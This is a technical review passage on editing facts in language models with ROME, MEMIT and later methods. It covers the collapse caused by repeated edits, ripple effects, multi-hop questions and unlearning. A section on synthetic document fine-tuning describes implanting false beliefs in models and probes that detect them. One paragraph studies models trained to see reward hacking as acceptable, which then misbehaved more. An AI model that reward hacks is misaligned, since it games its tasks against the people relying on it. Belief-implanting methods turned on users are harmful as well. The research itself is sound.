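An ordinary ROME edit barely harms a model, and Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch without ruining it. But facts go out of date one at a time, so a practical editor has to edit the same weights repeatedly. MEMIT can ruin a model within a few hundred edits when used this way.

### How the interference adds up

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what a run of ROME edits does to everything else in the memory. Let $\delta_i$ be the correction written by edit $i$, and $u_i = C^{-1}k_i$ the direction along which ROME writes it. After $n$ edits, the output for some other key $k_j$ has moved by

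$$W_n k_j - W_0 k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{u_i^T k_j}{u_i^T k_i}.$$

The number $p_{ij}$ is the overlap between the two keys after whitening. If it were zero for every pair of facts, we could make any number of edits without side effects. Each later edit interferes with an edited fact in the same way, so the oldest edits degrade first.

The sum grows faster if the corrections point the same way. In GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 components, one edit typically moves the output for another key by about 1/128 of the edit's correction. If the corrections are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the sum grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching 8% of one correction after 100 edits and 25% after 1,000. If they all point the same way and the overlaps have the same sign, the sum grows in proportion to the number of edits and reaches 78% after 100.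 Hu and colleagues describe the growth as linear, the worse of these two cases.

They measured $p_{ij}$ for 128 facts in every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones, and larger models in the same family had less overlap. In GPT-J's first layer, for example, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky have an overlap of 1.00. An edit there that makes French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's.

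Hu and colleagues attribute this to the two facts being related, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-J's first MLP layer receives only the embedding of the current token, so any two names that end in the same token have the same key. That would also explain why "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" score 1.00, and why the highest scores in that layer drop from 1.00 to 0.13 with nothing in between. The editing methods change later layers, where attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the name.

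A separate problem is that ROME and MEMIT measure the covariance $C$ only once, before the first edit. After a batch of edits with keys $K_1$, the memory also holds those keys and their values, so the next calculation should use $C + K_1K_1^T$. If the keys and target values stayed the same, making this correction after every batch would produce the same matrix as making all the edits in one large batch.

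If the editor keeps using the old $C$, new edits can interfere with earlier ones. Suppose the original keys lie almost entirely along the first axis of a plane, so that $C$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. An editor stores fact A under the key $(0, 1)$ and then fact B under $(0.6, 0.8)$. ROME writes B almost entirely along the second axis, because the old $C$ records almost no keys in that direction. The output for an original key $(1, 0)$ moves by only 1% of B's correction, but the output for A's key moves by 124%. If the editor had first added A's key to $C$, the two outputs would have moved by 60% and 80%, respectively.

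MEMIT's edits to layer 3 also change the inputs to layers 4 to 8, so the covariances measured at those layers gradually become inaccurate even for the original text.

### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracked this process one edit at a time in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It tested ROME on four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated within a set. Nearly every new edit succeeded until a breaking point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. Well before that point, the model was giving more wrong answers about neighbouring subjects and slowly forgetting its earlier edits.

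At the breaking point, the model lost almost all its edits at once, and new edits no longer worked reliably. It could also no longer do any of four language tasks: judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The edit that broke the model also broke a fresh copy when the researchers made it first, so accumulated edits didn't cause the sudden collapse. The cause was probably the mismatched keys in ROME's released program. ROME's sudden phase is therefore weaker evidence about repeated editing than its gradual phase.

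MEMIT's collapse is better evidence. The researchers wrote 2,000 facts into GPT-J one by one, and the sudden phase of forgetting began after about 1,400. Until then, the model had forgotten only about a third as many edits as it did under ROME, and had largely kept its abilities on the four tasks. GPT-2 XL, however, lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. This time, the fact that triggered the collapse did not cause one when it was edited first. The edited weights had drifted steadily from their original values, and the distance rose sharply when the sudden forgetting began.

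### Why the matrix keeps growing

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) traced the drift to the size of the edited matrices. They wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. The norm of an edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rose with every update. By the end it had grown more than tenfold under MEMIT and had doubled under AlphaEdit.

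A larger output matrix adds longer vectors to the residual stream. In the unedited model, layer 8's MLP accounted for 1% of the total length of all the vectors that layers add. This rose to 7% after the AlphaEdit run and almost 40% after the MEMIT run. After the MEMIT run, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Later layers rescale the stream before they use it, which greatly shrinks the contribution from the rest of the network.

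Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and argue that edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the others. The damage to general abilities fits this account well. Their explanation of why edits succeed is weaker, because edits worked much better once the researchers restrained the growth.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why growth can run away. For the simplest update, which writes along the key itself, the squared norm changes by exactly

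$$|W_n|^2 - |W_{n-1}|^2 = \frac{|v_{\text{new}}|^2 - |v_{\text{old}}|^2}{|k|^2}.$$

In the two-key memory, using the delta rule to make $k_2$ return $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$ raises the memory's squared norm from 3.125 to 4.125. The increase equals the squared length of the new value minus that of the old value.

The matrix therefore grows whenever new values are longer than the ones they replace. Liu and colleagues found that new values usually are longer, and that the gap widens as the matrix grows, because gradient descent computes each new value using a model whose vectors are already too long. Each edit then multiplies the matrix's squared norm by roughly the same factor, so the norm grows exponentially. The norms they measured during MEMIT runs on Llama-3 and GPT-J closely follow this curve. MEMIT's cap on its target states doesn't prevent this growth, because the cap is a fraction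 of the current state's length and rises with it.

### When a fact belongs to a larger structure

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* studies another kind of damage, to the way a model arranges related entities internally. The researchers arranged the same 2,048 made-up entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Each fact identified one entity by its position relative to another, such as "the entity two steps clockwise from this one in ring I". With up to four steps in either direction, the three rings gave 24 relations. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them, depending on the ring, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

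The researchers then used ROME to give one fact a wrong answer, one to four places from the right one. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities' vectors before and after the edit, with 0 meaning no change. The table shows the average distortion of a ring that the edit was supposed to preserve.

| Places between old and new answer | Change in recall, percentage points | Distortion |
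|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Distortion grows as the new answer gets farther from the old one, but most of the increase comes between one place away and two. In a linear memory, distortion should increase somewhat with distance, because a more distant answer needs a larger correction, which shifts the output for every overlapping key in proportion. But two steps along a ring are at most twice as far as one, so this doesn't explain why the distortion rose more than tenfold.

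Correcting facts that the model had learned wrongly also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy, though this correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

The researchers checked this in a real model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the months of the year also form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits, such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of August". The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. Mamba showed a similar pattern.

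The test is small, and each month received three edits, probably under the same key, so some of the damage may come from key collisions. The effect sizes also don't apply to large models. One edit could erase two thirds of the toy model's knowledge, while a single edit to a large model rarely does noticeable harm.

### Remedies for long runs of edits

The simplest remedy is to stop the search for a target value earlier. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to facts it learned in training, 0.77 to facts inserted by MEMIT, and 0.99 to facts inserted by EMMET. They then stopped the search as soon as the new object was the top prediction in every training context. This lowered the average probability to 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.61 for EMMET, and cut MEMIT's time per edit from 8.7 seconds to 3.3.

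Their second remedy limits the size of the change by adding a penalty $\lambda_n|W' - W|^2$ to MEMIT's objective. The update keeps its closed form:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C + K_1K_1^T + \lambda_n I)^{-1}.$$

They call the combination ENCORE. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
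| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with size penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The penalty helps more than early stopping with the facts, but less with the quality of the text. With both, the model showed no noticeable loss on six language tasks after all 10,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues put the previous limit, set by AlphaEdit, at about 3,000 edits.

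Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty on each step can leave the feedback loop in place, so they control the length of the target instead. They make some trial edits on the original model, record the typical length of a new value, and rescale every later value to that length. Growth then stops once the values being replaced are, on average, as long as the new ones. On Llama-3-8B, with one fact per edit, this delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000 edits, no longer collapsed during the 21,000-edit run. The rescaling didn't make single edits less effective.

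The difference between those two editors is also the best available hint that refreshing the covariance matters. AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits in its calculation, whereas MEMIT omits them and still collapsed early after its targets had been brought under control. But AlphaEdit also penalises the size of each change, which could explain the difference instead.

*CrispEdit* changes both how directions are chosen and the statistics used to choose them. For each layer, it uses the key covariance and the covariance of the gradients at the layer's output, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in each output direction. It allows only changes for which the two matrices together indicate little effect on the predictions. Its sequential version adds statistics from each round of edits to a running average, so that later rounds preserve earlier edits.

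The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 zsRE edits. The model answered the edited questions in freely generated text and a language model graded the answers, which is a harder test than the usual one.

| Editor | Edited questions | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
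| MEMIT | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 |

AlphaEdit keeps most of its edits but badly damages the rest of the model's performance. UltraEdit largely preserves that performance but loses most of its edits. The sequential version of CrispEdit is the only editor here that does well at both keeping edits and preserving other performance.

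UltraEdit is one of a group of editors built to make very many edits in sequence. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced these editors' stability over long runs to one shared step. For each new fact, the editor computes the gradient at the layer's output, which shows how that output should change. It then subtracts the running average of all the gradients so far and divides by their running spread. Subtracting the average removes the direction common to all edits, which would otherwise make interference grow in proportion to $n$. Dividing by the spread keeps the updates from growing.

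Ma and colleagues prove that the updates stay bounded and unrelated edits become nearly orthogonal if the gradient statistics settle over time. They also found that edits worked better when other edits had come before them, presumably because the running averages were more accurate by then. Their editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and full whitening of the gradients. After 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100, its efficacy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 90.6, compared with 86.1 for AlphaEdit and 0.1 for MEMIT. On Mistral-7B, StableEdit scored 87.4 and AlphaEdit scored zero. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a stream of real changes to Wikidata, StableEdit still scored 72.4 on the Llama model.

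Ma and colleagues report that StableEdit collapses without normalisation, with efficacy on Mistral-7B falling from 78.9 to 39.1. But the unedited model also scores 39.1, so the editor had written almost nothing. The test therefore shows that normalisation makes the updates large enough to work, but it isn't evidence that normalisation prevents damage. Weak edits may also partly explain why UltraEdit can be run for so many edits. It scored only 20% on the edited questions in the table above, and its final efficacy was 60 when Liu and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B with one CounterFact fact per edit.

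Garcia and colleagues avoid accumulation by replacing the whole MLP layer with a new one built to hold the revised facts. In small transformers, this gave almost perfect editing scores, while the scores of earlier editing methods dropped to about 30% when a tenth of the facts changed. The approach needs a full list of the facts in the layer, which nobody has for a pretrained model.

### How much of the damage is crosstalk

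The linear model accurately predicts the gradual phase, in which neighbouring facts and earlier edits fade. It also correctly predicts that this loss continues even when the norm is under control. When Liu and colleagues ran their editor on all of CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, specificity fell from 89.8 to 60.4, most of the way to the 49.1 scored by a model that MEMIT had wrecked. They say the editor shows no clear degradation over this run. Its efficacy was indeed 98 at the end, and the model kept most of its language abilities.

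Repeated edits probably make a model collapse mainly because the corrections grow. MEMIT broke Llama-3-8B after 400 single edits. If the corrections were unrelated and constant in size, interference across 14,336 key dimensions should by then have moved a typical output by only about a sixth of one correction. Overlapping subject keys would raise this figure, but probably by less than the growth in the corrections does. The formula for the norm uses only linear algebra, but the values that go into it come from a search through the later layers, and they get longer as edits accumulate.

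The later layers also determine how much harm a change does. Liu and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's internal vectors for 1,000 unrelated prompts before and after MEMIT edits. After 500 edits, the vectors had shifted and spread far outside their original range, so later layers were receiving inputs unlike any they had been trained on. ROME and MEMIT choose updates to limit the squared error at the edited layer, and that error is the same whether later layers amplify the change or are unaffected by it.

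*CrispEdit* directly tests the effect of this omission in an image classifier small enough for exact calculation. The researchers trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained it on pictures of clothing, allowing only changes that should preserve its performance on digits. For the same progress on clothing, the network forgot more about digits when they chose those changes by key covariance alone than when they used the curvature of the loss, which accounts for the later layers. Adding the gradient covariance to the key covariance removed most of the difference.

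## What an edited model does with its new fact

Suppose a single ROME edit changes a model's stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris without doing any damage. The model now answers "Paris" when asked where the tower is. A person who learned this would also conclude that the tower is in France and that Seattle has lost a landmark, but an edited model often gets questions about these consequences wrong.

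Much of this follows from how ROME writes the fact. It stores the new value in one layer, under the key that the model produces at the last token of the tower's name. MEMIT does the same in several neighbouring layers. The model can retrieve the new value only if a question contains the name, or something else that produces nearly the same key before the edited layer.

### Starting from the other end

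*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* points out that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement with the Space Needle first, so changing both takes two edits. In informal tests, after ROME was used to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, GPT-2 placed it there whenever the prompt named the tower. But a prompt that started from Rome brought up the Colosseum, and one that started from Paris still brought up the Eiffel Tower.

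The matrix itself contains enough information to go backwards. If the values are orthonormal, the transpose of an outer-product memory returns the key for each value:

$$W^T v_j = \sum_i k_i\,(v_i^T v_j) = k_j.$$

In the two-key memory, for example, $W^T$ turns $(0, 1)$ back into $(0.6, 0.8)$. But a transformer only multiplies by $W$. A prompt about Rome produces a different key, and ROME chooses its write direction to change the output for other keys as little as possible. This gives ROME good specificity scores, but it also keeps the edit from changing the answer to the reversed question.

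*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested a range of editors in both directions and found serious deficiencies in most. Ordinary training has the same problem, known as the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when the question starts from B. Some training objectives reduce the problem, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that they create a single record of the fact. The internal vectors looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction. Diffusion language models can fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence, so they can represent the reversed question directly. But an update fitted to one key may still fail to activate when the question starts from the other side, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The need for two edits, which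 ROME shares, therefore seems to come from how these models store facts.

### Facts that follow from the edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether an edit changes the other facts it should and leaves the rest alone. The test draws on 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. It counts only edits after which the model gave the new fact when prompted for it directly, and it uses only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit.

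One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table illustrates four of the six tests with this example and gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy on each, averaged over the three groups of facts.

| Test | Example question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition, edited fact first | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
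| Composition, edited fact second | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? (should not change) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The most serious failure is in the last row, where the unedited model would score 100 by design. ROME's score there means that editing one fact about a subject spoiled more than 60% of the tested answers about that subject's other properties. The standard specificity tests miss this because they cover other subjects. The likely cause is that all of a subject's facts share one value, which ROME protects with only one short prompt.

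Another of the six tests uses an alias for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting, higher than the one-key account would suggest. Many aliases share words with the main name, and the layers below the edit may already give two names for one person similar vectors.

Implied facts were harder to change for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts that need to change.

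If an edit doesn't affect a related question, the model should give its old answer. It did so in only 20.5% of 200 sampled failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. In 45%, the model wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The 20.5% figure understates how often edits leave answers unchanged, because the old answer is correct on relation-specificity questions and so doesn't count as a failure. But many edits clearly change the answers to related questions without correcting them.

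Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This scored 29 points higher than ROME on average with LLaMA and more than 10 points higher with GPT-NeoX.

### Questions in several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains in *MQuAKE*. They collected chains of two to four Wikidata facts, each of which GPT-J could recall on its own, and changed one or more facts in each chain. ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question about each whole chain, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

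In one example, two edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing. The answer to "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator?" then changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

The table shows GPT-J's results on 3,000 such chains. The first row is the unedited model's score on the original answers. For the last column, Zhong and colleagues prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

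| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Questions in several steps | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Even the unedited model fails most questions that require a chain of facts, although it can recall each fact in the chain. Edited models fail far more often, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods are "hard coding" facts into the weights instead of integrating them.

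The order of the layers may explain this. MEMIT edits GPT-J at layers 3 to 8 and ROME at a single layer in that range, whereas attention mostly extracts answers in the middle and upper layers. The name "University of Glasgow" doesn't appear in the question, so the model must complete two other lookups before it can identify the university, and by then the computation has passed the edited layers. Facts learned in ordinary training may be less affected if several layers hold copies of them.

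If this is right, writing out the steps should help, because each intermediate name then becomes part of the text and passes through every layer, including the edited ones. Edited models do improve, with ROME's score more than doubling, while the unedited model gains nothing. ROME still reaches only half of the unedited model's score, so names missing the edited layers can't be the whole problem.

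The results were similar for real changes. On 1,868 questions about facts that changed between April 2021 and April 2023, GPT-J edited with ROME recalled every new fact but answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly, or 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. With MEND, it reached 38.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%.

Zhong and colleagues also stored the edits as sentences outside the model and looked one up at each step. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the first set of questions this way when they stored the edits for one question at a time.

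In *From Style to Facts*, a large study of fine-tuning in Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the models also had trouble applying new knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

### When the model has to write the whole answer

The usual editing tests make even the direct question easier than it would be in practice. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used editing methods to correct the ones a model had got wrong. After editing, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of these correctly, averaged over six methods, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

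The average slightly understates how well the editors that rewrite a memory matrix performed, because two of the six editors instead add new components to the model, and those scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, and MEMIT scored 55.2%.

Yang and colleagues then changed the test one part at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

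| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another language model grades the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

In the third row, the test no longer uses teacher forcing, in which the test program gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before the model predicts the next token. With teacher forcing, a model that would have gotten the first word wrong can still get credit for the second. In the fourth row, answers that share only some tokens with the right one no longer get partial credit.

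The biggest drop comes in the last row. The usual test cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides whatever follows. One model, edited to name the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these errors probably occur because ROME's search for a value rewards the model for producing the new object but does not teach it to stop afterwards.

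On some tests, edited models still recall the new fact reasonably well when asked for it directly. On CounterFact, ROME's efficacy in Llama-3-8B fell from 99.9% to 87.7% when Yang and colleagues used a stricter evaluation.

### When the new object turns up everywhere

An edit can also be too easily triggered by unrelated text. After ROME edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". Every token after "Louvre" can attend to the vector at that name, which now strongly promotes "Rome" as an output. ROME's search for that vector does little to penalise this side effect.

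Edited models vary in how strongly they express a new fact. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-2 mentioned Rome in free text about the tower much more often than it had mentioned Paris before. Tests with other cities gave mixed results, so an edit does not always overshoot in this way.

Edits can also spread to related subjects, as we would expect from crosstalk. One ROME edit changed what GPT-2 says cheese is made from. It also lowered the probability of "milk" for cheddar, feta and gouda, usually without changing the top answer, but had no visible effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese. It's hard to say what should have happened. A fact about all cheese ought to carry over to cheddar, while a fact about cheddar shouldn't carry over to gouda. The overlap between keys doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is the same in both directions.

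### Training on documents instead

Researchers who want a model to treat a new fact as true in every context now often use synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the fact for granted, then train the target model on these texts.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this with prompting and with AlphaEdit, using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts that ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. "Belief" here means only that the model's behaviour and internal vectors resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues measured it in three ways.

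The test of generality used tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. Prompting and document training both did well, and AlphaEdit did poorly.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The model often abandoned facts given in its prompt, and facts inserted with AlphaEdit failed as well. It mostly kept facts learned from documents, though the absurd ones were fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

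The third test used linear probes, simple classifiers that separate true from false statements using the model's internal vectors. A standard probe generally classified facts from both prompts and documents as true, except the most absurd ones. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them. But it missed all the document-trained facts about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

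This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Each false fact was a story of several paragraphs, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. Short edits such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" left out the context that connects them. Longer ones put so much text before the edited position that the key no longer represented the subject cleanly. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't help. The experiment therefore shows that triples are a poor format for a complicated story, but it is weaker evidence of how AlphaEdit would handle a simple fact, such as the location of a tower.

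A ROME edit also needs far less data and time, just one sentence and a few seconds. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, plus an equal number of ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Two side experiments help to explain why documents work better. In the first, with the number of training texts fixed, making the texts more varied hardly improved answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tasks that use the fact indirectly. This fits the idea that different kinds of document present the fact in different contexts, so training stores it under many keys. The second experiment limited the weight changes to rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit. This worked badly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. A low rank evidently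 isn't what makes an edit shallow, though such training usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

Document training can also make a model bring up its new fact where it isn't relevant. A model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked for general advice on a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each document with a special tag reduced this. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, left out both because they wanted the fact to come up more readily.

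Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training on documents about a single fact also weakened a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the start, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact in 9% of its answers, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. This method avoids a new training run for each fact, but the facts held up less well when a user challenged them.

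A model that passes these tests may still hold the old association. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem, as acceptable. Models that learn to reward hack often start to behave badly in unrelated situations, and the documents were meant to break that link. The trained model defended the new view even in debate. But after it had learned to reward hack, its misbehaviour scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The same method did steer later behaviour when the documents created a new association instead of overriding an old one. The view that reward hacking is acceptable is more an attitude than a fact, so the result may not apply to edits of facts such as a tower's location.

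### A test of storage, or a practical tool

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. They warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false. These caveats are a fair defence against some of the criticism. A linear memory has no step that works out consequences, so changing the output for one key shouldn't be expected to update everything that follows from the new fact. The memory model also predicts that the edited model will miss the reversed fact.

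The results on relation specificity fit the associative-memory model less well, at least in its simple version, where one key-value pair holds one fact. If the Space Needle's city and architect were stored as separate pairs, an editor could change one without affecting the other. The heavy losses suggest that they share a value, as experiments on unedited models had already indicated. The repeated names and the misplaced "Rome" probably come more from the search for the new value than from the matrix that stores it. A better search could penalise both without changing the update formula.

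Whether an edit spreads to related facts also depends on the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained language models on a dataset of relational facts. Some of the models developed a bilinear representation, in which each relation has a matrix $M$ that scores a subject $s$ and an object $o$ by $s^T M o$, and the transpose $M^T$ scores the reversed relation. In these models, an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse and to facts that depend on it logically, but in models without this structure it did not. Nobody has shown that large pretrained models have enough of this structure for ROME's edits to spread in the same way.

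## Erasing facts and undoing edits

Sometimes the aim is to remove a fact without replacing it. For example, a model may have memorised someone's phone number, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have personal data deleted. Researchers call removing information from a trained model "unlearning".

When a memory is a sum of outer products, a pair can be removed by subtracting its outer product. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tests a model with this kind of memory. Subtracting one of five facts cut accuracy on that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to chance, and did not harm the other four.

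We can't erase a fact from a trained layer by subtracting its term, because nobody has a record of the terms. Editing methods don't need that record. They overwrite the value for a key, so an editor could erase a fact by setting its value to zero. This works perfectly in the two-key memory, where ROME's formula turns the least-squares matrix into one with rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 0)$. The new matrix returns zero for $k_2$ and still returns $(1, 0)$ for $k_1$.

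In a transformer, the same edit would set the layer's output for "Space Needle" to zero. That output seems to carry many properties of the tower, so the edit would delete the architect along with the city. Other layers, and some attention heads, could still add "Seattle" to the residual stream. Researchers who use editing to erase facts instead write a new value that makes the model output something else.

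### What to write in place of the fact

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, compared several targets for such an edit. They erased facts from GPT-J one at a time, then tried to recover each old answer from the edited model. They counted an attempt as a success if the answer was among 20 candidates. The table shows roughly how often they could recover the answer from the model's internal vectors after a ROME edit.

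| Target of the edit | What the model should say | Recovered, CounterFact | Recovered, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed object | anything but "Seattle" | about a quarter | over two fifths |
| Empty answer | "dummy" | over a third | nearly three fifths |
| False answer | "Paris" | nearly all | under half |

No target is reliably safe, and the targets rank differently on the two datasets. The false answer did worst on CounterFact, perhaps because a vector that promotes one city also promotes others, including the right one. That wouldn't explain why the false answer did much better on zsRE.

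Twenty guesses is generous, since a list of 20 major languages would often include a person's native language without any information from the model. But even a single guess was right almost one time in five on CounterFact after an edit towards the empty answer. Rewording the question also recovered nearly three in ten of these facts. More answers were usually recoverable after MEMIT edits than after ROME edits. On zsRE, almost nine in ten were recoverable after MEMIT edits towards the empty answer.

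Patil and colleagues then changed the edit's objective so that it also removed the answer from the vectors between the edited layer and the output. With ROME, this reduced the share of answers recoverable from internal vectors to a few percent on both datasets, but with MEMIT the share stayed above a third. The change didn't help against reworded questions, which still elicited more than a quarter of the CounterFact answers after ROME edits. Stronger edits lowered that fraction, but also reduced the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 28 percentage points.

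A refusal is a more natural target for a chatbot than "dummy". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, edited Llama-2-7B to say that it didn't know the answers to 40 questions about the real world. They scored the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, which was 0.82 before editing. AlphaEdit lowered the score to 0.08 on the erased facts, while the score on other facts was still 0.69. ROME and MEMIT lowered it almost to zero on both, so the model also failed on questions it should still have answered.

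The same refusal can answer many questions, so Li and colleagues also merged 80 questions into 16 groups of five and made one edit per group. ROME and MEMIT then did almost as well as AlphaEdit. This fits the earlier evidence that these editors break down when they make many separate edits to the same weights.

Longer targets seem to make the breakdown worse. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a Llama-2-7B model trained on facts about made-up authors and tried to erase a tenth of them. When they used ROME to write full-sentence false answers or polite evasions into the model, it often produced no output.

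With "dummy" as the target, a statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one that had never seen the erased facts. None of the four ordinary unlearning methods compared passed this test. However, the edited model's overall score for what it should have kept fell to 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the model that had never seen the facts. The test compares the probabilities the models assign to right and wrong answers, so a badly damaged model may pass without having selectively forgotten anything.

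### Is the old fact still there?

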